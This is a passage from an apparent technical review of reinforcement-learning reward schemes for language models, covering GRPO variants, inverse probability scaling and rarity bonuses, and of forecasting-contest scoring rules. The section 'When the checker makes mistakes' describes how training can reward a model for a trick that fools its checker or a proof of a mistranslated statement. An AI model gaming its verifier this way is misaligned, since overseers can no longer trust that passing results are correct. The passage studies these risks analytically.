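Suppose six of eight solutions use the formula, five of them correctly. The seventh factors the expression correctly, and the eighth tries another method and fails. With a power of 1, each correct formula solution gets an advantage of 0.10, and the factoring solution gets 0.58. The incorrect formula solution gets −0.29, and the eighth solution gets −1.73. Like Differential Smoothing, this scheme penalizes an unusual error more than a common one.

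Hu and colleagues report the average of pass@N as N goes from 1 to 128. On problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 20.7% before training, 18.4% after plain GRPO and 24.2% with the strategy bonus.

They also collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked how many of the human methods appeared among 32 attempts. The trained model found more methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the original model found two. They did not report this test for plain GRPO, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

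### Learning less from easy questions

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, reduce the loss of rare answers without rewarding rarity. They begin with the chance that a group of N responses triggers an update but contains no example of some rare correct kind. Let μ be the chance that a response is correct and τ the chance that it is of the rare kind. The group must miss the rare kind and contain both correct and wrong responses, which happens with probability

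(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance of missing the rare kind. The other two remove the groups that are all correct or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. If μ is 50% and τ is 2%, the result is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Middle-sized groups, which developers often use to save computing time, are the worst.

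They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Small groups preserved rare answers partly because the model learned less, and their pass@1 was the lowest.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by a power, usually the square root, of the share of wrong responses. If seven of eight responses are correct, the factor is 0.35, and if only one is correct, it is 0.94. The model learns less from questions it already answers well, where more training would mainly reinforce the solutions it already produces most often. With groups of 8, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%.

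Plyusov and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions, with groups of 8:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| Standard GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO with smaller updates | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1% | 69.1% |
| Differential Smoothing | 37.7% | 73.8% |
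| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% |

On these problems, the unlikeliness reward did no better than making smaller updates. Differential Smoothing was best for someone who can check 256 answers, and F-GRPO was best for someone who wants one. On benchmarks outside mathematics, no method recovered the untrained model's pass@256 of 70.7%, though Differential Smoothing came close with 68.3%.

### A rare route and an unpopular conclusion

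He, Fried and Welleck give the model the statement it has to prove. The model can choose unusual steps, but every proof that Lean accepts establishes the same statement, so the bonus rewards an unusual route to an accepted conclusion. But in the running example, answer B is itself an unpopular conclusion, and the argument for it may be ordinary. LatGPT could have earned a bonus for rare routes by finding a new way to calculate the planets' positions from Ptolemy's system, while still saying that the earth stands still.

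A model rewarded for rare correct proofs gets no practice in judging when most people are wrong. The training also does little to make it careful, because a failed proof wastes only computing time. Differential Smoothing's 73.8% success rate within 256 attempts is useful if a checker can pick out the correct answer. A user who asks once and cannot check the answer gets the single-attempt success rate of 37.7%.

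Plyusov and colleagues compared GRPO and F-GRPO on mazes with only one correct path, where a rare correct response is also a rare answer. With groups of 4 to 128 responses, pass@256 was 67–77% under GRPO and 76–97% under F-GRPO. So these methods can preserve rare answers as well as rare routes to an answer, but "rare" still means rare among the model's own attempts, not unpopular among people.

If the model were free to choose what to prove, a rare route could lead to an unpopular conclusion. For example, it might find a disproof that Lean accepts of a conjecture that most mathematicians believe. The model did not have that choice in any of these experiments.

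### When the checker makes mistakes

The formula multiplies the bonus by the checker's verdict, which can be wrong. If the checker wrongly accepts the least probable of 32 attempts, that attempt earns 0.99, while a correct proof that was the most probable earns 0.75, so training would favour the error. A trick that fools the checker is likely to be rare at first, when the bonus is largest. Once the trick becomes common, it loses the bonus but still earns 0.75, while a failed attempt that doesn't fool the checker earns nothing.

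Lean is about as reliable as a checker can be, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement. A program translated most of the training theorems from ordinary mathematical language, and a bad translation can make a hard problem trivial. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement would still earn the reward.

The checks in the other experiments are weaker. Plyusov and colleagues reward a solution only for its final result, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right number counts as correct. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can misclassify solutions. If it labeled a flawed solution with the right answer as a new strategy, that solution would earn a larger reward than a sound one that used the usual method.

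A checker can also reject a correct unpopular answer, as an answer key written by astronomers in 1550 would have rejected heliocentrism. The bonus doesn't help in this case because it multiplies the answer's reward, which is zero.

The rank penalty of 0.25 limits the damage from wrongly accepted answers, because a rare answer can earn at most a third more than a common one. Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency removes that limit, so an error that appears once in 32 attempts could earn 32 times as much as an answer that appears every time.

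## Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

A model that gives answer B in one sample out of ten has few chances to earn a reward for it. A trainer can compensate by dividing the reward for each answer by that answer's probability. A correct B then earns 10, while a correct answer that the model always gives earns 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) calls this inverse probability scaling (IPS). It can produce either a calibrated model or a reckless contrarian, depending on whose probability the trainer divides by.

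### Why common answers get ahead

Sinha and colleagues analyse a model that picks one answer from a list. The model keeps a number, called a logit, for each answer, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If each update moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, logit i changes at the rate p_i a_i. For any two answers i and j,

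rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Two correct answers that each earn a reward of 1 have the same advantage a, so the rate is a(p_i − p_j). The more common answer pulls ahead, and the wider gap increases its lead further.

The researchers showed the effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. The model found both early in training, but under GRPO it ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly every time.

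d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found a similar loss in language models. They used problems with many correct answers that a program can tell apart. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 of its attempts at 128 graph-colouring problems, but its eight attempts at each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

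The objective of maximizing expected reward doesn't favour one correct answer over another, though Sinha and colleagues blame it for that preference. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* points out that a model that always answers correctly earns the maximum whether it repeats one correct answer or uses them all. The preference comes from the learning rule used in training. With the natural gradient, a different learning rule, the log ratio of two answers' probabilities, ln(p_i/p_j), changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so two equally correct answers keep their original ratio.

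### How fast one correct answer takes over

When two answers are equally correct, the growth in the ratio between their probabilities slows as the model stops making errors, because their advantage shrinks. This is an exception to Sinha and colleagues' claim that the ratio between two answers grows exponentially. If the model is wrong with probability e, its average reward is 1 − e, so a correct answer's advantage is e. If the two answers have probabilities p_i and p_j, the logarithm of their ratio grows at the rate e(p_i − p_j), which approaches zero as e does.

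Take a question with two correct answers, at 30% and 20%, and one wrong answer at 50%. Solving the equations gives:

| Ratio between the correct answers | Error rate | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 330 |
| 100 | 0.0014% | 36,000 |

The ratio between the two answers grows roughly as the square root of training time, or nearly in proportion to time if there are many wrong answers. With square-root growth, going from a ratio of 10 to 100 takes about a hundred times as long as all the training before it. If growth were exponential, it would take about as long as going from 1 to 10. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the growth but doesn't change the ratio at a given error rate. If a developer stopped training when the error rate reached 4%, the model would still give both answers, at a ratio of about 3 to 1.

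Real training is noisier because the model learns from small groups of samples. In a simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, all the correct answers started out equally likely. Chance made one of them more common in the samples, and GRPO amplified that lead until the others had nearly disappeared. So collapse is a real danger, but the equation doesn't show that it happens exponentially fast.

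### Whether a penalty for drifting prevents it

Sinha and colleagues also claim that collapse is independent of KL regularization, the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. But adding the penalty changes what training maximizes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out where training ends if it succeeds completely. The final probability of each answer is proportional to

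(its probability under the reference model) × exp(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers earn the same reward, the second factor cancels from their ratio, so the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio whatever the value of β, as Gai and colleagues also found. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise finds that the penalty replaces collapse with a stable mixture. The claim of independence is therefore wrong for the usual penalty.

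However, the penalty only preserves the old imbalance, and it gives little protection when rewards differ. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model, an extra reward of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a common setting. In practice, a penalty may not preserve much variety. Sinha and colleagues used a penalty in their language-model experiments, and the models trained with GRPO still found only a minority of the correct answers.

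GX-Chen and colleagues use this sensitivity as a remedy by adding a small amount to the reward of a correct answer that is rare under the reference model. With β at 0.001 and a ratio of 15 to 1, an extra 0.0027 makes both answers equally likely.

### What division does

IPS gives answer i the reward r_i/p_i, where r_i is its ordinary reward. Sinha and colleagues show where this leads:

1. The model samples answer i with probability p_i, and the trainer moves the model's settings along ∇ln p_i, in proportion to r_i/p_i.
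2. The average update is the sum over all answers of p_i × (r_i/p_i) × ∇ln p_i. The p_i cancels, leaving the sum of r_i∇ln p_i.
3. This changes logit i at the rate r_i − p_i R, where R is the sum of the rewards of all the answers.
4. The rate is zero when p_i = r_i/R.

Training therefore moves each answer's probability toward a share proportional to its reward. Two equally correct answers end up equally common, and an answer with twice the reward of another ends up twice as common.

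The proof that training reaches this point from any start uses the sum of −p*_i ln p_i, where p*_i is r_i/R. Training lowers this sum at a rate of R times the sum of (p_i − p*_i)². Because the first sum has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling at a steady rate, so the gaps between p and p* must shrink to zero.

As with the reward of correctness minus probability, the trainer has to treat p as a fixed number in each update. The average of r_i/p_i is R whatever probabilities the model assigns, so if the trainer also accounted for how the update changes the denominator, the model would learn nothing.

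### How this leads to the log score

If only one answer is correct, its reward before division is 1 and all the others are 0. Dividing by the model's probability p makes the average update ∇ln p for the correct answer, which is the update that raises the log score fastest. *RL2ML* (2026) states the same relation in reverse, that the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p. Subtracting p from the reward, instead of dividing by it, led to the Brier score.

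Suppose B is correct on a share c of the questions that look alike to the model. The average update is

c∇ln p_B + (1 − c)∇ln p_A,

which is zero when p_B = c. The model thus learns to sample B as often as B is likely to be right. For c = 0.3, the average rewards are:

| Model's current probability of B | Average reward for B | Average reward for A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the crowd's share) | 3.0 | 0.78 | rises |
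| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.75 | falls |

At first, B's reward is almost four times A's. B's reward falls as the model gives B more often, and the two rewards are equal when the model gives B 30% of the time. If c is 0.6, training stops increasing B's share at 60%.

This honesty lowers accuracy, as it did under the plain reward. When c is 0.3, the model is right 58% of the time instead of 70%. A user who asks once and gets B also can't tell that it was the less likely answer. But someone who draws many samples can estimate the 30% from how often B appears, or take the majority answer, which is A.

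Davis and Recht see no general reason to maximize the logarithm of the chance of being right rather than the chance itself, because a model that could answer every question perfectly would maximize both. The choice matters when the model can't tell which questions have B as the answer, because only maximizing the logarithm keeps its probability of answering B at 30%.

In practice, the trainer has to estimate p from a group of samples. With one correct answer, this amounts to averaging ∇ln p over the correct responses and skipping any group that has none. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arrives at this method by expanding the logarithm:

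ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the first term. With N samples, the method covers the first N terms, and the later ones matter most when correct answers are rare. If a question has several correct answers, this method differs from IPS because it divides by the total chance of a correct answer, not by the chance of each one, so it doesn't even out their chances.

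### Why the tested version loses this property

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS inside GRPO, a combination they called IPS-GRPO. IPS-GRPO counts how often each answer appears in the group, divides each reward by that frequency, then runs an ordinary GRPO update. That update divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes the scaling when only one answer is correct.

For example, suppose 4 of 16 samples give the only correct answer. Its frequency is 0.25, so IPS raises its reward from 1 to 4. Every other reward is zero, so the standard deviation also quadruples, and the correct answer's advantage stays at 1.73.

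So on questions with one correct answer, IPS-GRPO is the same as GRPO. In the running example, it would train the model to answer A every time at a credence of 0.3. The two methods differ only when the verifier accepts at least two different answers in one group, in which case rarer accepted answers get larger advantages. A developer who wants the log score has to leave out the division by the standard deviation.

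### Dividing by the crowd's share

A developer who wants the model to find what most people miss might instead divide the reward by the share of people who give the same answer. In the running example, a correct B would earn 1/0.1, or 10, and a correct A would earn 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

At a credence of 0.3, B earns 3.0 on average and A earns 0.78, the same as when the model itself answers B 10% of the time. But the crowd's share stays at 10% however often the model answers B, so the reward for B never falls. Training therefore pushes the model toward B until it always answers B, even though that answer is wrong 70% of the time.

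Let s be the share of people who answer B. The model earns more by answering B when

c/s > (1 − c)/(1 − s),

which simplifies to c > s. B pays whenever the model's credence exceeds the crowd's share:

| Credence in B | Average reward for B | Average reward for A | How often B is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 95% |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.44 | 40% |

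Here the formula encourages reckless contrarianism. The model's credence of 0.3 may be perfectly calibrated, and it may assign A a higher probability, but the reward still favours B. If one astronomer in a hundred had accepted Copernicus's theory in 1543, this reward would have trained LatGPT to assert it at any credence above 1%. It would have done the same for any other theory with so few followers.

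The rewards match the payoffs of a bet at the crowd's odds, where a dollar on B returns ten dollars if B is right. Someone who thinks B has a 30% chance of being right should take that bet. But a user who asks which answer is true wants the more likely answer, even if another answer is the better bet.

Dividing by the model's own probability is safe only if the developer keeps updating that probability during training. If the developer finds that B appears in 10% of samples before training and divides by that number throughout, the denominator is fixed, just as it is with the crowd's share. The model again learns to answer B whenever its credence in B is above 0.1.

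### Results on small sets of answers

Sinha and colleagues first tried IPS-GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO ended up in one region, even with a bonus for randomness. IPS-GRPO reached all four, and the gap between its probabilities and the target was about one-ninth of GRPO's. On a four-dimensional grid, the gap was only 29% smaller than GRPO's.

They then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers. The model has to find causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical rules that fit observations. Every valid answer earns 1, and the score is the share of all valid answers that the trained model produces over repeated samples.

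| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL is an earlier method that also tries to match probabilities to rewards. The researchers' conference poster, *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL*, gives 26.9% instead of 31.6% for GRPO on block structures, but both are far below 90%. The score doesn't count invalid answers, so a model could do well on it while making many errors.

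IPS-GRPO also has a floor, ε, on the frequency it divides by, so a correct answer can earn at most 1/ε. Without a floor, a correct answer that appears once in a group of 64 would earn a reward of 64, and such large rewards can make training unstable. If the floor is high, however, the method no longer distinguishes between rare answers.

The 43.9% for causal graphs came from groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2, the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor. At that setting, a valid answer earns 5 whether it appears once, twice or three times, so the best result used only part of the correction. With groups of 4, the method found 17.6% of the graphs, hardly more than GRPO. Larger groups did not reliably help. At a floor of 0.2, groups of 8, 32 and 64 found 42.0%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

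### When answers seldom repeat

In the last test, on drug discovery, a model proposed molecules and a program scored them on how well they should bind to a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, how easily chemists could make them, and other properties. The table shows how many different molecules scored above a threshold. The strict task allowed only certain chemical reactions and half as many evaluations.

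| Task and threshold | REINVENT | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Standard, 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Strict, 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| Strict, 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

REINVENT is an established method for this kind of work. The comparison doesn't include plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing by frequency. That part may have been small, because if all the molecules in a group are different, they have the same frequency. IPS then multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO cancels that number when it divides by the standard deviation.

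*MIPS* (Sandhu, Sinha and Liu, 2026) examines this weakness on grids of different sizes by measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, where 0 is a perfect match. On a grid with 64 possible outcomes and groups of 512, IPS-GRPO got within 0.0005. On a grid with 4,096 outcomes and groups of 1,024, its distance was still 0.43, not much better than GRPO's 0.57. The group had to be several times larger than the number of possible outcomes to get close to the ideal.

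Their alternative, MIPS, estimates an answer's probability from one sample. A model can reach the same answer by many routes, and the probability of the answer is the sum over all of them. A second model learns how likely each route is, given the answer. Then

probability of the answer = probability of the route / probability of the route given the answer.

If a route has a probability of 1% and accounts for a fifth of the times the model reaches an answer, that answer's probability is 5%. On the grid with 4,096 outcomes, this method reduced the distance to 0.0009 with groups of 1,024.

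Sandhu and colleagues also drew 50,000 molecules from models trained on another chemistry task. GRPO produced one distinct molecule, IPS-GRPO produced 17, and MIPS produced 45,794. MIPS found 70 high-scoring groups of molecules, and the other two methods found none.

The molecules MIPS produced were more varied but scored lower on average, at 4.47 compared with 6.54 for the single molecule that GRPO kept producing. A score above 7 counted as high. The average was lower because MIPS aims to make probabilities proportional to rewards, and mediocre molecules earn some reward too. MIPS also assumes that every outcome earns a positive reward, whereas a plain 1-or-0 reward gives wrong answers 0. The researchers did not test it on language models.

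### A verifier that is wrong one time in a hundred

If each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, answers that the verifier accepts by mistake get some probability too. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the verifier always accepts, and 100 wrong answers, each of which it accepts 1% of the time. The correct answer has an average reward of 1, and each wrong one has an average reward of 0.01, so the average rewards of all 101 answers add up to 2. Under exact IPS, the correct answer settles at a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer at 0.01/2, or 0.5%.

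The model is therefore wrong half the time, although the verifier makes the right decision at least 99% of the time on every answer. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.5% earns 200 when the verifier accepts it. That happens once in a hundred tries, so its average reward is 2, the same as the correct answer earns each time. With 1,000 wrong answers that the verifier accepts this often, the model would be wrong 91% of the time. Open questions can easily have that many wrong answers.

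The plain reward works much better with the same verifier. *Rate or Fate?* finds that, in GRPO and similar methods, verifier errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The popular correct answer keeps its lead for the same reason that it crowds out other correct answers, so the advantage for popular answers that IPS removes also protects against verifier errors.

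A floor can restore that protection. With a floor of 0.1, a wrong answer earns at most 10 when the verifier accepts it, so it averages at most 0.1. The correct answer always averages at least 1, so the wrong answers die out. In this example, any floor above the 1% false acceptance rate would be enough.

The floor also removes some answers worth keeping, because it does not distinguish a correct answer that seldom succeeds from a wrong one that the verifier seldom accepts. If a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the floor is 0.1, training eliminates B when the model's credence in B is below about 9%. At credences of 30% and 60%, the floor does not change the frequency at which B settles.

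### Bonuses for rarity alone

Some rewards for rare answers don't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) analyses one such bonus, −ln(count/K), where K is the number of samples in the group and count is how many of them give that answer. In a group of 16, an answer that appears once gets 2.77 and one that appears every time gets 0.

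Mohri and colleagues show that this bonus trains the model to maximize entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across answers. Used alone, the bonus would make the model answer A and B equally often, regardless of the evidence. That may suit a tool for generating story ideas, but not one for answering factual questions.

The bonus is still unsafe when added to a reward for correctness. If the bonus has weight λ, each answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to exp(reward/λ). With one correct answer, 100 wrong ones and a perfect verifier, the correct answer gets 60% of the probability when λ is 0.2, and 7% when λ is 0.5. There are so many wrong answers that a small incentive to try each one adds up. IPS with a perfect verifier would bring the correct answer to 100%, because wrong answers earn zero reward, and zero divided by any probability is still zero.

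They also suggest a gentler bonus of 1 minus the answer's frequency. In a group of 16, a unique answer gets 0.94 instead of 2.77. This limits the bonus for rare answers, which should make training more stable, but a rare error still gets the same bonus as an equally rare correct answer.

### Limiting the bonus to correct answers

Several methods reward variety only among correct answers and limit how much a rare answer can gain. Hu and colleagues divide each solution's advantage by a power of the number of solutions that use the same strategy. This never multiplies an advantage by more than 1, so a rare correct strategy keeps its normal advantage and common ones get less. The gains outside mathematics were modest. For Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@N for N up to 128 rose from 27.0% with GRPO to 29.9% in physics, and from 62.8% to 63.2% on medical cases.

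*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* adds a penalty when a model gives some correct answers more often than others. It shifts advantage from common correct responses to rare ones while keeping the total advantage of correct responses the same as in GRPO. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, this raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points.

d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward unchanged. The first time the model finds a particular correct answer, they store the response, and they then keep training on all the stored responses equally. The model practises an answer it found once as much as one it finds every time. Accuracy and variety both rose for all three model sizes tested. The method suits problems that a program can check exactly. With a less reliable verifier, a single mistaken acceptance could put a wrong answer into the store, where it would get as much practice as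 a correct one.

Checking correctness does not make it safe to divide by the crowd's share. A wrong B already earns nothing under that reward, and B still averages 3.0 at a credence of 0.3. What matters is how much more a correct B earns than a correct A. If it earns k times as much, B pays whenever the model's credence in it exceeds

1/(1 + k).

Dividing the reward by shares of 10% and 90% makes k equal to 9 and the threshold 0.1. Capping k at 3 would raise the threshold to 0.25. The rank-based bonus for rare proofs, where k is at most 4/3, keeps the threshold at 0.43 or above. k has to be 1 for the model to choose B only when B is more likely than A, and that removes the bonus for unpopularity.

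## Forecasting contests and scores measured against the crowd

Dividing the reward by the crowd's share trains a model to answer B whenever its credence in B exceeds the crowd's 10%. Forecasting contests also reward people for knowing better than the crowd, but many do so by subtracting the crowd's score from each forecaster's. A forecaster who matches the crowd then earns nothing, and everyone still does best by stating an honest credence. Much of this incentive for honesty is lost when the organizer gives a prize only to the top scorer.

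### Subtracting the crowd's score

Let p be the forecaster's stated probability of B and q the crowd's. With the log score, the forecaster earns ln p − ln q if B is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it is false. If the crowd puts B at 10%, the scores are:

| Stated probability of B | Score if B is true | Score if B is false | Expected, credence 0.6 | Expected, credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
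| 0.1 (the crowd's) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 0.95 | 2.25 | −2.89 | 0.19 | −1.35 |

At either credence, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting it honestly. A forecaster who is 60% confident in B loses most of the expected gain by claiming 95%.

The expected relative score is the expected score of the forecaster's probability, p, minus the expected score of the crowd's, q. If the forecaster can't influence the crowd, the second term doesn't depend on p, so the p that maximizes the first term also maximizes the difference. Under a proper scoring rule, that p is the forecaster's true credence, c. With the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects to beat the crowd by (c − q)². If q is 0.1, that margin is 0.25 at a credence of 0.6 and 0.04 at 0.3.

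Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) used this idea to design payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, subtracting the average payment to all the other forecasters from each forecaster's payment. The Peer score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is a forecaster's log score minus the average of everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

Honesty remains optimal even if the crowd knows more than the forecaster. But multiplying a forecaster's score by a rival's probability can reward misreporting, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose the organizer multiplies the score by the probability that a rival gave to B, and the rival always knows the answer. The score then counts only when B is true, so the forecaster does best by stating 100% for B, whatever they believe. Division can also reward misreporting. If the organizer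 divided each Brier score by the crowd's probability for what happened, a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in B would do best by stating 79%.

The condition that forecasters can't influence the crowd often fails. If a forecaster with credence 0.6 persuades the crowd to move from 10% to 50% before the organizer records its forecast, the forecaster's expected gain falls from 0.75 to 0.02. Misleading the crowd into forecasting 1% would raise it to 2.09. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that contests therefore discourage people from sharing what they know. Eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and one top-ten forecaster said they commented less because sharing put them at a disadvantage. A forecaster could also submit bad forecasts from fake accounts to make the crowd average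 easier to beat.

In GRPO, subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change what the model learns, because every response to a question gets the same deduction and GRPO already subtracts the group's average. The deduction matters when someone adds up scores across different questions, or when a forecaster can choose which questions to answer.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In a prediction market, the crowd's probability changes with every trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, applies the subtraction to each trader in turn:

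1. A sponsor posts a starting probability.
2. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one.
3. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the log score of the probability they posted, minus the log score of the one they replaced. A constant sets how much money each point is worth, and a trader with a negative total pays.

Suppose B starts at 10%, one trader moves it to 30%, and another moves it to 60%. If B is true, the first earns 1.10 points and the second 0.69. If B is false, they lose 0.25 and 0.56. The totals are 1.79 and −0.81, the same as for one forecaster who moved the probability from 10% to 60%, because the intermediate 30% cancels out. The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade. Starting at 10%, the sponsor can lose at most ln 10, or 2.30 points.

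Someone who trades once and cares only about average winnings does best by moving the probability to the one they believe. But people dislike risk, so they may not move it that far. Someone who plans to trade again might profit by first misleading other traders, as in a contest.

Hanson shows that each tiny change in the probability amounts to a fair bet at the current odds. The rule can therefore act as an automated market maker that always offers a price, even when no other trader will take the opposite side.

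### Underpriced and probably true

In this market, a share that pays $1 if B is true costs about 10 cents. A trader who gives B a 30% chance of being true values the share at 30 cents, so buying it is a good bet. But B is still probably false, and a model that told users B was true would usually be wrong.

At a credence of 0.6, B is both underpriced and probably true. If the price were 80 cents, B would be overpriced, and a trader with the same credence should sell it while still giving B as the more likely answer.

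A purchase shows only that the trader's credence is above the price. If a developer trains a model on trading profits and then uses it to answer questions, its answers need to include its credences, or users may mistake an underpriced answer for a likely one.

### When only the top score wins

Relative scores encourage forecasters to report what they believe, as long as they want the highest expected score. But someone competing for a single prize wants the best chance of finishing first, which can require a forecast that differs from what they believe.

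In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model a forecaster who cares about both the score and beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated people can therefore look overconfident in a contest, and anyone using their forecasts has to correct for the exaggeration.

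Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize by predicting one event. The first believes it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate but worsens her expected Brier score.

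With more contestants, a prize can also reward dissent for its own sake. Suppose ten people forecast the running example, and nine of them put B at 0% in the hope of winning if A is right. The tenth believes B has a 30% chance of being right. If he also says 0%, all ten tie whichever answer is right, and he has a 10% chance of winning the draw. If he says anything higher, he wins alone if B is right, so his chance of winning is 30%. Dissent gives him the better chance whenever his credence in B is above 10%. A single prize can thus have the same effect as dividing the reward by the crowd's share.

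Sempere and Lawsen simulated a small tournament to see how much exaggeration helps. A forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 others on five questions about numerical quantities, scored by the rule Metaculus used at the time. Honest forecasts put the forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected from chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Those figures may be slightly too high, since they come from the most successful of many distortions tried. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

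At least one contest winner has described doing this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on American college basketball run by Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The large number of questions did not stop him from strategizing. The contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, according to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021).

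### Why the best forecaster may hedge

A contestant who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Exaggeration makes a total score more variable, which helps someone who needs luck to win, but the leader wants less variation. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that she may get it by moving her forecasts towards everyone else's.

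In their example, each event has one outcome with a 90% chance, but only the best forecaster knows which. The others say 50% each time, so their average Brier score is always 0.25. If she honestly says 90%, she beats them as long as the less likely outcome happens in fewer than 30% of the events. If she says 70%, that limit rises to 40%. With nine events, saying 70% instead of 90% raises her chance of winning from 94.7% to 99.2%.

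Monroe and colleagues show that the incentive to hedge persists with any larger number of events, which contradicts the common belief that honesty becomes optimal in a long contest. But the benefit of hedging becomes very small. With 32 events, the honest forecaster already wins 99.92% of the time, so only someone who cares about nothing but winning would bother to hedge. People who rely on the forecasts still lose a lot of information when the leader hedges. If she knows that an outcome has a 90% chance but reports 70%, she makes only half the correction she could have made to the crowd's 50%.

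The paper also finds that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are well matched and unsure enough about how their scores will compare. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to be more common than hedging in real contests, because a single forecaster is seldom far ahead and a good forecaster in a large group has to beat the luckiest of the others.

### Event lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some different forecasts must give the same chance of winning. They instead draw the winner by lottery, with better odds for better forecasts.

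For a single event with n contestants, a contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The chances always add up to 1. Each contestant's chance rises in a straight line with their own proper score, so the forecast with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning.

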